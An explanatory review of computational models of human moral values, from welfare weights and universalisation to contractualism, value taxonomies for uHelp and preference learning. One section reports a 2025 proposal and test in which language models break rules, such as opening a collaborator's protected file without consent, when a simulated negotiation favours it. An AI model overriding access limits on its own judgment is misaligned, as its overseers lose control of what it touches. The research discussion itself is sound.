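She drives her father, and it would take six patients to change her mind. Choices are noisy, as in inverse planning, so with β = 1 the chance that she drives him is 65%. If she regards all five people as members of the same cooperative community, the weight she gives each of them rises by 0.05. The totals become 3.3 for her father and 3.6 for the patients, and she is then more likely to cover the shift than to drive him.

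An extension of the model adds rules by subtracting a penalty from an action's utility if the action breaks one. If the nurse had promised her father the lift, the penalty for breaking a promise could be enough to make her keep the appointment after all.

### Learning other people's weights and changing one's own

Children rarely hear adults state their moral weights, but they do see adults make choices. In the model, a child uses Bayes' rule to infer the weights from these choices. Someone who helps one relative over four strangers, but six strangers over one relative, probably values a relative about five times as much as a stranger. The child can then predict how this person would treat a cousin who has just moved to town.

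The child also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, and estimates the group's average along with each person's weights, so a few observations of one member help it estimate the others' weights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 agents in two groups, with a learner who saw up to 2,000 decisions, mostly by relatives and members of its own group. The learner quickly worked out their weights but remained uncertain about the other group's. The simulation gave the learner the amount of welfare at stake in each decision, which a real child would have to guess. The child could not tell from one choice whether an adult cares more about a relative or just thinks the relative would benefit more.

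Knowing other people's weights doesn't yet give the child any of its own. In *external alignment*, learners move their weights towards those of people they value. They choose the weights w that maximise

−Σᵢ aᵢ Σₚ (wₚ − wᵢₚ)²

where aᵢ is how much the learner values person i, and wᵢₚ is that person's weight on principle p. The best choice is an average of everyone's weights in which the people the learner values most count most. Suppose a child values her mother at 3 and everyone else at a total of 1. If the mother's weight on kin is 0.6 and the others' is 0.2, the child adopts (3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.5. Her new weights change whom she values, so she repeats the calculation until it settles.

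Averaging can spread a moral outlook but can't create one that nobody in the society holds. *Internal alignment* can, because it adjusts a person's principles to fit their feelings about particular people. The learner maximises

−Σᵢ [aᵢ − Σₚ wₚ fₚ(i)]²

The first term in the brackets is how much the learner values person i, feelings included, and the second is the value implied by the principles alone. Suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.5 to her in-group and 0.1 to all people, and knows nine insiders and ten outsiders. She values each insider at 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and each outsider at 0.1. Then she falls in love with one of the outsiders, which raises his value to 1.1. The average for outsiders is now (9 × 0.1 + 1.1) / 10 = 0.2. After one round of adjustment, her weight on all people has risen to 0.2 and her weight on the in-group has fallen to 0.4. She now values the other nine outsiders twice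 as much as before, although her feelings towards them haven't changed.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues contrast loving a saint with loving a sinner. Someone who admires Martin Luther King may copy his impartial values, which is external alignment. Huckleberry Finn's friendship with Jim, who has escaped from slavery, conflicts with the moral theory Huck already has but doesn't give him a new one to copy.

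They then simulated moral change over many generations. Each simulation began with agents who mostly valued their kin and in-group, and in each generation some of the learners formed an attachment to someone besides their caregiver. When these attachments formed at random, about half were to someone in the other group. With 5% of agents forming one in each generation, the society hardly changed. With 15% it became impartial after many generations, and with 25% impartial principles dominated after only three. When attachments depended on how often people met, few were between groups, and even with 25% it took about ten generations for impartial principles to prevail. Without internal alignment, there was almost no change, whatever percentage of agents formed attachments.

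A moral exemplar could also shift a society within one generation, and the shift was larger when the exemplar influenced 75% of agents rather than 25%. It stopped growing afterwards unless later generations continued to remember the exemplar.

Simulated societies that were impartial stayed impartial even when people formed attachments mainly within their own group, because someone who already values everyone has no inconsistency to resolve when they make a friend. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a moral ratchet, but it holds only for positive feelings. In another simulation, a learner who came to hate one person moved towards narrower principles.

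These results follow from the model's assumptions and use no historical data. For instance, the need for internal alignment follows almost directly from the fact that averaging can't produce anything new. The model also allows people to respond to the inconsistency only by changing their principles. A homophobic father who learns that his son is gay may do that, but he may also treat his son as an exception, love him less or live with the contradiction. The model therefore probably overstates how easily affection for one person changes attitudes to a whole group.

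In 2018 Richard Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and several colleagues applied the approach to real answers from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't save everyone. The researchers described the characters by general features, such as age, and inferred each visitor's weights on these features together with the group's average weights. This let them predict a visitor's other choices from a few answers, and to do so better than simpler models. The result supports the claim that people's weights can be learned from little data. It doesn't test the principles of kinship and reciprocity, because the characters in the dilemmas are all strangers.

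### What if everybody felt free to do that?

Weights on welfare can't explain why many people feel obliged to vote. One vote almost never changes a national election, so staying at home harms nobody. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, studied a clearer example of the same problem. A lake can support a few people who use a powerful new fishing hook, but the fish will die out if many people use it. If only one man uses it, he gains and no one loses, so his choice is acceptable under any set of positive weights. Yet many people object by asking what would happen if everybody did that.

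Taken literally, the question proves too much, since society would collapse if everyone became a dentist. Levine and colleagues therefore interpret it as asking what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do it. Most people have no wish to be dentists, so the freedom does no harm. What matters is the number of interested parties nᵢ, the people who would act if they saw nothing wrong with it:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ[U(0) − U(nᵢ)] + k))

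U(n) is the total welfare when n people act, τ sets how strongly welfare affects the judgement, and k sets how strict people are when the two totals are equal.

In the main experiment, 608 participants judged John or someone in a similar story, such as a mushroom picker. The lake had 20 holidaymakers and would certainly lose its fish if more than seven used the hook. In one version, nobody else wanted to use the hook. In the other, the other 19 all wanted to use it but had decided not to because they were worried about the fish. In both, John knew that nobody else would use it. The action was acceptable to 76% of participants when the others weren't interested in the hook, but to only 44% when they were.

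The model can reproduce both figures exactly, with k = −1.15, τ = 1.39 and a loss of one unit if everyone felt free to act. This proves little, since two adjustable numbers can fit any two percentages. Comparing the pattern with the predictions of other explanations is more informative.

| If people judge by | Effect of having 19 interested people instead of none |
|---|---|
| The actual outcome | None, because only John will act |
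| The outcome if all interested people do act | None, because the fish would die out with or without John |
| Existing rules | None, because no rule forbids the hook |
| What others seem to think is wrong | John's action seems worse |
| Universalisation | John's action seems worse |

A second experiment, with 250 participants, separated the last two explanations. All the other fishermen now refused the hook out of commitment to traditional methods, and they didn't know it could endanger the fish. John's action was acceptable to 51% of participants when wide use of the hook would have destroyed the fish population, and to 93% when it would have done no damage. The fishermen's moral views were the same in both versions, so those views can't explain the difference.

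In another experiment, John owns a tour boat and wants to use a new engine oil. He would profit even if everyone used the oil and the fish died. Even so, fewer participants found his action acceptable when the fishermen were also interested in using the oil (42%) than when they weren't (71%). Participants were therefore considering everyone's welfare and not only whether John's plan would defeat itself, which is the test some philosophers in Kant's tradition would suggest.

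Levine and colleagues then varied both the number of interested people and the point at which the fish would start to suffer. Acceptance fell fastest around that point, and a statistical model that included it fitted the judgements better than one based on the number of interested people alone (p = 0.013). However, 55% of participants found John's action acceptable every time and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers with the numbers, and they clearly showed the predicted pattern. Universalisation seems to be one method that a minority used here. Levine and colleagues accept this, and they never proposed universalisation as the main source of moral judgement.

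Dislike of free-riding could explain some of the same results, because John benefits from the restraint of others who would also like to catch more fish. In the first experiment, 86% of participants accepted universalisation as a good explanation of why his action was wrong, and 56% accepted unfairness. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by testing a story in which a machine, rather than other people's restraint, keeps the number of users low.

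Levine and colleagues tested children aged 4 to 11 and found evidence of universalising. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had thought it appeared only in adults, and usually only after philosophical training.

### What everyone affected would agree to

Describing moral values as weights or rules doesn't explain where the weights or rules came from. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, which first appeared in 2024, Levine, Chater and colleagues propose that both are shortcuts to agreement. *Contractualism* is the philosophical view that right actions or rules are those that people would agree to under suitable conditions. *Resource-rational* methods make good use of limited time, information and thought. In this theory, full negotiation would be best, but people usually settle for methods that use fewer of these resources.

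They use the mathematician John Nash's 1950 solution to bargaining problems as an example of an ideal agreement. It selects the deal that maximises the product of what each side gains compared with having no deal. Suppose two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. If the first gets x tokens, the product is x × 2(10 − x), which is highest at x = 5. The two people therefore split the tokens equally and receive $5 and $10, a total of $15. Giving all ten to the second person would produce $20, but the first would have no reason to agree.

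The solution also reflects bargaining power. Suppose two people divide $10. Without a deal, the first would get nothing and the second would get $4 elsewhere. If x is the first person's share, the product of their gains is now x(6 − x), which is largest when the first gets $3 and the second $7.

People can save effort by imagining or remembering a negotiation instead of holding one, and by agreeing on something more general than the case at hand.

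| What the agreement covers | Negotiating | Imagining a negotiation | Reusing an old agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | Two friends split a taxi fare | Guessing whether a colleague would let you take a snack from her desk | Doing what you both did last time |
| How much each person's welfare counts | A health agency debates its priorities | Working out from a friend's anger how much she expects you to value her | Relying on a settled sense of what you owe a friend |
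| A rule | Fishermen agree on limits | Asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it | Leaving the usual tip |

Kleiman-Weiner's weights belong in the second row and universalisation in the third. The theory also explains why weights vary with the situation, which a single fixed set of weights can't represent. A schoolteacher gives his pupils' interests great weight in class but not on a family holiday, because he took on responsibility for them only at work.

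The most direct evidence is for imagined negotiation. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which participants judged a case where a man can earn a lot of money by painting his neighbour's house blue while the neighbour can't be reached. Their judgements depended on how much of the money the neighbour would receive, and a model of what the neighbour would have accepted predicted these judgements better than models based on rules or total welfare. In *Contractualist Concerns Shape Moral Decisions and Moral Judgments*, Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun (2022) found that concern for what others would agree to influences moral decisions as well as judgements.

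Levine and colleagues exclude several kinds of moral judgement from the theory. People condemn some acts that harm nobody, such as eating certain foods. They feel a duty to care for their children without thinking of a bargain. Many people also think it wrong to employ a desperate worker for very low pay, even though both sides agree and both gain. In the $10 example, one person gets less because they have nothing to fall back on, and the bargaining solution gives them no ground for complaint.

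### Applying the theory to AI

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, recommend that AI systems use the same set of shortcuts. An AI would follow rules in ordinary cases and simulate a negotiation in unusual or important ones. Formally, it would choose the method m with the highest expected value of

(product of everyone's gains under m) − (cost of using m)

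They tested the idea on four language models with 120 easy cases, in which the rule gave the right answer, and 120 hard ones, in which everyone would benefit if the AI broke it. In one case, the AI had to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it couldn't reach. When told to follow rules, the models gave short answers that were accurate on the easy cases but often wrong on the hard ones. When told to simulate a negotiation, they scored nearly perfectly but gave the longest answers. When told to choose between these methods, they fell in between on both length and accuracy, and the smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most.

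The researchers wrote the "right" answers themselves, using the contractualist solution, so high scores show that the models could apply the theory, not that the theory is correct. The formula also has a problem, because subtracting a cost makes the result depend on the units used to measure each person's welfare. Nash's solution alone doesn't depend on them. In the token example, counting the first person's gains in cents multiplies every product by 100, and the equal split is still best. But the equal split's product rises from 50 to 5,000, so a negotiation with a cost of 100 looks wasteful when those gains are in dollars and well worth it when they are in cents. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one option, but any version would need a way to put costs and benefits on the same scale.

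### Objections to morality as bargaining

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory in June 2026. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people to judge the outcomes that rational bargaining theory recommends in two scenarios. In one, more than 80% found the outcome immoral, and in the other this was the most common answer. An outcome can therefore satisfy the theory's ideal and still strike most people as wrong, though two scenarios can't show how often bargaining and morality diverge. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, argue that people bring standards of fairness to a negotiation, especially when one side is weaker. If so, the agreement can't be the source of those standards.

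Animals and future generations have interests that matter, but they can't negotiate. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, uses judgements about both groups to argue that the theory leaves out more of ordinary morality than its proponents admit. Even if a person imagined bargaining on behalf of a cow or a great-grandchild, neither would have any bargaining power, because neither has anything to offer or withhold. Any protection they received would have to come from something other than bargaining.

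Stanford and Poulin, in *The difference between street parking and slavery*, object that people experience moral obligations as imposed from outside and not open to change, unlike the terms of a deal. This is a strong objection to the idea that people consciously treat morality as negotiable, but a weaker one to the idea that they inherit old agreements as rules, since someone who learned a rule as a child may never have thought of it as an agreement.

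The theory also implies that people use methods that take little effort mainly when time or information is short. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) disputes this, partly because simple learned responses persist and influence judgements. Cushman's participants may be an example, since they recoiled from firing a fake gun even though they already knew it was harmless. In their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues say that the commentaries helped to clarify the theory's limits, and they use them to revise it.

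### One number for each person's welfare

All these models need a number for how well off each person is. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues allow this number to include pleasure, knowledge, liberty and even purity, but they combine everything into one total. They acknowledge that people may treat some goods as impossible to exchange for others. Someone who would not betray a friend for any sum of money doesn't seem to be comparing two amounts on one scale. A very large penalty for betrayal would reproduce the refusal, but it would also imply that a large enough sum would persuade that person to betray the friend.

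The single number also hides most of what Schwartz's questionnaires measure. The model counts both the nurse's ambition and her wish for independence as part of her own welfare, so it can represent a conflict between her and her father but not one between two of her own values. The weights don't cover merit either. People often think that whoever did more of the work should get more of the reward, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues accept that their model can't express such proportions.

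Adding up different people's welfare requires the further assumption that a unit of welfare means the same for each of them. Nash's solution avoids this assumption, as the example with cents shows, but it still needs a single scale for each person. A patient deciding between a longer life and a less painful one would have to put both on that scale before anyone could bargain on the patient's behalf.

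### The cost of thinking a moral problem through

Levine and her colleagues assume that some methods of moral judgement cost more than others. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, try to explain what makes a moral problem costly. They represent it as a network of people and other entities whose situations affect one another. *Breadth*, b, is the number of entities and connections that someone considers. *Depth*, H, is the number of steps ahead that they trace the consequences. In the simplest version of the model,

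cost = r × b + t × b × Hᵖ

The numbers r and t set how much effort it takes to represent the situation and to trace its consequences, and p is at least 1. Suppose all three are 1 and a person can put in at most 100 units of effort. They can look nine steps ahead with a breadth of 10, four steps with a breadth of 20, and only one with a breadth of 50.

The example is a social network with two extremists, two moderates and one user who connects them. A moderator can penalise only the extremists or the connecting user as well. Penalties immediately reduce extreme views but cause resentment that spreads. The scores below measure total welfare, so higher (less negative) scores are better.

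| Steps considered | Penalise extremists only | Penalise the connecting user too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead penalises all three users and ends up 0.32 worse off in the long run than one who looks ten steps ahead. Too little breadth can cause the same loss, because a moderator who puts the extremists and the connecting user in one category has to treat all three alike, however far ahead they look. Both moderators want the same things as one who chooses well, so someone can make a bad moral decision without having bad values.

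Kanwal and colleagues chose the network and its numbers, so the example shows that such errors are possible but not how common they are. They also assume that the moderator knows exactly how resentment spreads, which removes one of the main difficulties of real moral decisions.

They then describe ethical theories as strategies for different amounts of computation. A utilitarian considers many people but simply adds up their welfare. Rules save effort by ruling out most options in advance, and virtue replaces calculation with trained habits. In their version of contractualism, a contractualist considers few people but examines the consequences for each in depth, then picks the action that is best for whoever does worst.

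They call these descriptions caricatures, and the last one shows a limit of the whole approach. Levine and colleagues treat agreement as the ideal and maximising welfare as a shortcut, whereas Kanwal and colleagues treat total welfare as the ideal and contractualism as one of the strategies for approximating it. Even with unlimited computing power, someone who maximises total welfare would give all ten tokens to the second player, Nash's solution would give each player five, and someone who wanted the worse-off player to do as well as possible would give the first player six or seven. All three calculations are easy, so limits on computation can't explain these differences.

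## Values as data structures a machine can reason over

Some computer scientists represent a value as a data structure that links its name to conditions a program can check, because weights on people's welfare don't specify what fairness requires in a particular hospital or neighbourhood. People can read such a structure, argue about it and correct it. The difficult step is choosing conditions that match what people mean by the name, and the most detailed proposal gets this backwards in its main example.

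### From a word to something a program can check

Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *A computational framework of human values for ethical AI*, define a value as a *taxonomy*, a graph that runs from a general idea down to concrete tests. They developed the framework in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024), which they reissued in February 2026 with the same formulas, and in the longer *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (2024). Formally, a taxonomy is

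V = (N, E, I)

N is a set of nodes. *Label nodes* hold words such as "fairness", and *property nodes* hold conditions that a program can test. E is a set of arrows, each from a more general node to a more specific one. I gives each node an importance, which can be undefined. The arrows never form a loop, but a node can have several parents. For example, "equal treatment" can come under both "social justice" and "equality". Property nodes are always at the bottom. Their conditions can be about an action itself, such as whether someone lied, as well as its results.

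The main example is uHelp, an app that finds people in a user's social network who can cover a shift or lend chairs. Single parents in Barcelona told the designers that they didn't want members who kept asking for help and never offered any. For them, fairness meant a balance between giving and receiving help. In a second community, volunteers supported older people, who would mostly ask for help, and fairness meant sharing the work equally among the volunteers.

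| Property | Intended meaning | Ideas above it |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | A member's requests are in proportion to their offers of help | Balanced give and take; reciprocity; fairness |
| p₂ | A member's requests are in proportion to the times others chose them to help | Balanced give and take; reciprocity; fairness |
| p₃ | Volunteers do roughly equal numbers of tasks | Balanced division of labour; fair treatment; fairness |

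Osman and d'Inverno imagine that the app starts with p₂ and adds p₁ later. Under p₂ alone, a member who often volunteers but whom nobody picks would lose the right to ask for help, but once p₁ is added, her offers count.

### Importance, context and who holds a value

Importance runs from −1, for something a community opposes, to 1. In a *coherent* taxonomy, each parent's importance is an aggregate of its children's. Osman and d'Inverno require that the order of the children makes no difference, that children of equal importance give the parent the same importance, and that raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's. Only some kind of average meets all three conditions, and they use the ordinary mean. If reciprocity has an importance of 0.8 and fair treatment 0.7, fairness has 0.75. People therefore need to supply only some of the numbers, and a program can often work out the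 rest or report that the numbers are inconsistent. Osman and d'Inverno think AI systems can be coherent and could help people become more so, though they don't claim that people are coherent.

Changing the context changes the importances but not the graph. The volunteers supporting older people give p₁ and p₂ an importance of 0 and p₃ an importance of 0.9. A zero is meant to remove a property from consideration, but it still lowers an average. Reciprocity would have an importance of 0 and fair treatment 0.9, so fairness would average 0.45. The community would seem only half committed to fairness because it rejects one interpretation of it. The 2023 procedure avoids this by deleting irrelevant branches before averaging. The procedure in the longer 2024 paper keeps them in the calculation and hides them only in the display, although, according to the text, the ideas above p₃ inherit its 0.9.

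Individuals and groups can each have a taxonomy, and a program can also store what one person believes another's values to be. The framework doesn't specify how a group should agree on a shared taxonomy. A company might choose the taxonomy for its robot, an elected board might choose one for a hospital, and the users of an app might vote on theirs. In the uHelp example, an existing voting-style method combines the importance that three members assign to each property. Combining whole taxonomies, which Osman and d'Inverno leave for future research, is harder because members may disagree about what fairness includes as well as how much each part matters.

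### Scoring behaviour

To measure how well some behaviour e fits a taxonomy, the program finds the degree sd(e, p) to which it satisfies each property p. It multiplies each degree by the property's importance, adds the results and divides by the number of properties:

A(e) = Σ I(p) × sd(e, p) / number of properties

Suppose a mutual-aid community has incentives that encourage volunteering and strict rules that spread the tasks evenly. It satisfies p₁ to degree 0.5 and p₃ to degree 0.9. If p₁ has an importance of 1 and p₃ has 0.5,

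A = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475

The 2024 papers call this a weighted average, but a weighted average would divide by the total importance (1.5) instead of by 2, which can change the result a lot.

| Case | Dividing by number of properties | Dividing by total importance |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.475 | 0.63 |
| Both properties fully satisfied | 0.75 | 1 |
| Original example plus a fully satisfied third property of importance 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.66 |

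Under the published rule, a community that did everything it valued perfectly would score only 0.75. A community scoring 0.475 would drop to 0.35 if it met one more minor standard. The score falls whenever the new property's importance times its satisfaction is below the current score. Even an irrelevant property can lower it. The definition of a context keeps every node, so p₂ should arguably count here with an importance of 0, which would reduce the score from 0.475 to 0.32.

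Dividing by total importance needs a correction because importances can be negative. In the 2023 paper, the volunteers supporting older people give the three properties importances of −0.5, −0.5 and 0.9. These add up to −0.1, and dividing by a negative number would turn good scores into bad ones. Dividing by the sum of their absolute values, 1.9, avoids this.

This affects comparisons between communities, or of one community over time, since Osman and d'Inverno expect taxonomies to grow. It doesn't affect a choice between two policies in one community with a fixed taxonomy, because both scores have the same divisor. The fault is in the suggested formula rather than the framework, which allows other ways of combining the properties.

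### A ratio the wrong way up

The papers explain fairness in the first community as not asking for more help than one volunteers. But they define p₁ as

requests / offers > 1

A member satisfies this only by asking more often than offering. The degree of satisfaction also rises with R, the ratio of requests to offers. It is (R − 1) / (max R − 1) when R is above 1, and R − 1 otherwise. The table applies this formula to three invented members, with a maximum ratio of 5. The last column uses offers divided by requests instead.

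| Member | Requests | Offers | Satisfaction as printed | With the ratio reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Luis | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Marta | 2 | 10 | −0.8 | 1 |

As printed, the property gives the maximum score to Ana, the kind of member the single parents wanted to keep out. Reversing the ratio corrects this, but Luis, who gives as much as he takes, still scores 0 because the reversed version rewards generosity rather than proportionality. If "in proportion" means roughly equal, satisfaction should be highest at a ratio of 1 and fall on either side.

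Reversing the ratio can change whether a community seems fair. Suppose its members make three offers for every request, and p₃ is still satisfied to degree 0.9. With the reversed ratio, p₁ is satisfied to degree 0.5 and the community scores 0.475, as in the published example. With the printed ratio, p₁ is satisfied to degree −0.67 and the community scores −0.11, and incentives to volunteer would lower that score further.

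The error appears in the 2023 paper, both 2024 papers and the 2026 reissue. The later papers do correct a similar error in the 2023 formula for p₃, which lacked a minus sign and so would have given full marks to the most unequal division of work possible. They also change the importance that the second community gives to balanced give and take. It was negative in 2023, because the volunteers didn't want such a balance, and 0 from 2024, because they considered it irrelevant. With the negative importance and p₁ as intended, an older person who offered help in return could lower the community's score.

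The coherence condition can't detect any of these problems, because it compares importances and ignores what the properties test. A program can prove that a community satisfies p₁, but not that p₁ expresses balanced give and take. Osman and d'Inverno expect the people affected to agree on the general ideas and engineers to write the properties, so the people who know what they mean by fairness may never check the formula. Showing them cases like Ana's and Marta's would be a simple safeguard. To its credit, the framework makes such errors visible, because anyone can read p₁ and notice that it is inverted. Some philosophers have a deeper objection, doubting that any list of properties could capture a value such as fairness.

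Osman and d'Inverno are working with doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona on software that would give feedback on how well medical decisions fit four standard values of medical ethics. Three doctors there agreed that justice ranks first, followed by avoiding harm, respect for patients' autonomy, and doing good. Discussions with doctors also added cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life. Osman and d'Inverno offer this as evidence that some experts can state and rank their values. It is not yet evidence that anyone can turn "autonomy" into a property that doctors would accept. Comparing the software's scores with the doctors' own judgements of the same decisions would test that.

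### What it means for two values to conflict

A doctor who overrides a patient's refusal of treatment may do good but reduce the patient's autonomy. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) defines such conflicts, which the taxonomies don't. It gives each value a level that an action can raise, lower or leave unchanged, depending on the state of the world. Two values *conflict* for a given action and state if the action raises one and lowers the other, and *conform* if it raises both or lowers both.

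In one example, a shopper values frugality and quality. Buying a flimsy $100 table instead of a sturdy $200 one raises frugality and lowers quality, so the values conflict. If the sturdy table is half price, buying it raises both.

Two values are *inherently* in conflict if every action that affects either of them, in every state, raises one and lowers the other. Chhogyal and colleagues give the example of valuing a free market and valuing a regulated economy. A program can classify a set of values that contains such a pair as inconsistent without considering any particular action. Two values that are both inherently in conflict with a third must also always rise and fall together, so the researchers propose treating them as one value.

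These results depend on which actions and states are in the program's model. If the model contains only the two tables at full price, frugality and quality are inherently in conflict, but adding the discount ends the conflict. A program whose model leaves out options could therefore wrongly classify someone's values as contradictory. The definitions also record only whether a value rises or falls, so they can't distinguish a small sacrifice from a large one.

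*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) applies a similar idea to pairs of clinical choices. Each choice promotes, violates or is neutral towards each of the four medical values. To count as a dilemma, a pair must involve at least two values, and the two choices cannot both promote or both violate the same value. The choices must also promote different values, violate different values, or differ on one value, with one choice promoting it and the other violating it. These rules alone are too permissive, because a pair could qualify even if one choice promoted both autonomy and the patient's good while the other violated both, which would make the decision easy.

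*Value-based argumentation*, developed by Trevor Bench-Capon and Katie Atkinson, is a way to settle conflicts without numbers. The program represents a dispute as a set of arguments that attack one another, and records the value that each argument promotes. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. Suppose a colleague argues that the nurse should take the job for the sake of her career, and her brother argues that she should stay for their father. For someone who ranks family above achievement, the brother's argument survives and the colleague's doesn't. Someone with the opposite ranking reaches the opposite conclusion. The method explains how reasonable people can disagree, but somebody still has to decide which value each argument promotes. Osman and d'Inverno suggest extending it so that people could also argue about what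 a value means and how important it is.

### Learning a group's values from comparisons

A program could learn the meanings and importances of values from examples instead of relying on engineers to write them down. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, propose a method that uses two kinds of comparison. People say which of two options they prefer, and they also say which option better serves each value. From the second kind, the method learns a function Aᵢ that scores how well any option serves value i, and everyone shares these functions. From the first, it learns groups of people with different weights:

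score of an option = Σ wᵢ × Aᵢ(option), where the weights wᵢ add up to 1

The difference between two options' scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. Suppose rail passengers value thrift and comfort, and half give thrift a weight of 0.7 while the other half give it 0.3.

| Train | Thrift | Comfort | Score for thrifty group | Score for comfort group | Score with equal weights |
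|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Expensive | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Averaging the two groups' weights makes the trains equally good, which nobody in either group believes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore describe a society's values as a set of value systems rather than one compromise. They judge the set by its representativeness and conciseness. *Representativeness* is the share of people's stated preferences that their own group's weights reproduce, averaged over everyone. *Conciseness* is how often the two most similar groups disagree about which option is better. Giving each person a separate group would maximize representativeness but could create groups that hardly differ.

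The researchers tested the method on real data about train route choices. They also examined whether the learned value systems reflected the stated purpose of a trip, such as shopping or business. Such a link would make the groups easier to interpret, but it could also mean that the weights describe a trip rather than a traveller. The same person may ignore the ticket price on a business trip their employer pays for and care about it on a weekend trip.

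Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to sequences of actions and learn a way of acting for each group. Demonstrations alone may show only which behaviour is best, not how to rank the rest, so their program instead uses people's comparisons of pairs of sequences, including poor ones. They tested it in two artificial environments.

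Comparisons would probably have exposed the reversed ratio in uHelp. If members say that Marta's behaviour is fairer than Ana's, a function that ranks Ana higher contradicts their answers. But a learned function may be much harder to read than p₁, so people may not notice if it depends on something irrelevant.

Both versions of the method also assume that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much weight they give it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think this is realistic in many settings, such as medicine. The assumption fails for uHelp if researchers pool the two communities. If the volunteers share the work equally and the older people never offer help, the single parents might call this less fair than an arrangement where everyone gives and takes, while the volunteers might call it fairer. A single fairness function would rank the two arrangements wrongly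 for one of the communities, and no choice of weights could correct that.

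## Values as criteria for meaningful choices

The single parents and the volunteers who used uHelp meant different things by "fairness", and nobody could have known this from the word alone. One way to find out what people mean by a value is to ask what they pay attention to when they use it to make a choice. Researchers at the Meaning Alignment Institute built a method on this idea. A language model interviews people about their values, and the participants then vote on which values are wiser in which situations. Nearly nine in ten of the 500 Americans who tried it felt well represented. The trial did not test whether the interviews had found what guides people's choices, and there are signs that the model influenced the answers.

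### Weighing desires and judging them

The method starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's distinction between two ways people evaluate their desires. Taylor (2012) draws it in *What is human agency?*, an essay from the 1970s about what makes someone a responsible human agent. He builds on Harry Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their own desires, like the addict who wants not to want the drug.

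Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates Taylor's distinction between weak and strong evaluation with a day at the beach. Someone choosing between vanilla and strawberry ice cream takes whichever they feel like. This is *weak evaluation*, because they don't judge the worth of the two desires. If a child starts drowning while that person is eating, they see saving the child as more worthy than finishing the ice cream, without comparing how strongly they want each, and they would not want to be someone who saw it otherwise. This is *strong evaluation*, in which people class desires, motives, emotions and whole ways of life as higher or lower, noble or base.

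Weak and strong evaluations differ in whether losing the desire reflects badly on the person. Someone who stops liking vanilla has only changed their taste, but Taylor thinks others would rightly see someone who stops caring whether people drown as insensitive or morally perverse. By this test, the nurse's liking for a short commute is a weak evaluation. Her concern for her father is probably a strong one, because she would think less of herself if it faded.

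A utility function assigns a number to both kinds of desire, so a strong enough craving could in principle outweigh the child. Taylor criticises utilitarianism for ignoring differences of worth between desires, and he has long opposed explaining human behaviour on the model of the natural sciences. It is therefore surprising that a data format draws on his work. According to Meijer, he later added that the standards used in strong evaluation are independent of people's desires and choices. The Meaning Alignment Institute's method does not rely on this claim.

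### From a distinction to a definition

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. In the paper's example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with a dear friend wants a place that is open and that is intimate enough for the two to reconnect. Only the intimacy criterion expresses a value, because intimacy is part of what the person cherishes about the friendship, while the restaurant needs to be open only so that they can have dinner there.

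Excluding instrumental criteria isn't quite enough to reproduce Taylor's distinction. People enjoy the taste of vanilla for its own sake, yet choosing by taste is weak evaluation. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore also require the criterion to connect the choice to something the person wants to uphold, honour or cherish. This requirement does most to separate values from other criteria, and only the person choosing can say whether a criterion meets it.

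In this account, an *attentional policy* is anything a person looks for when choosing. The policy is *constitutive* if the person considers paying attention to that thing part of living well. A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. Under this definition, "honesty" covers several values. One person who values honesty pays attention to the limits of the evidence for a claim, another to how a listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether their words feel true to who they are.

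The nurse's preference is to stay. Her rule might be that children look after their parents, and her one-word value might be "family". A list of attentional policies would be more specific. It might include moments when her father wants company but wouldn't ask for it, and chances to hear stories he hasn't told before. From this list, but not from the word "family", one could guess that paying a carer would not have freed her to take the job.

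### From an interview to a card

Participants in the trial first picked one of three deliberately divisive questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks for advice. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters carried at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. GPT-4, the language model that conducted the interviews, then asked participants what ChatGPT should consider when answering.

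People often reply with a rule or a slogan. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 four ways to continue:

- ask what the participant attends to in similar choices
- ask what good thing the rule is there to protect
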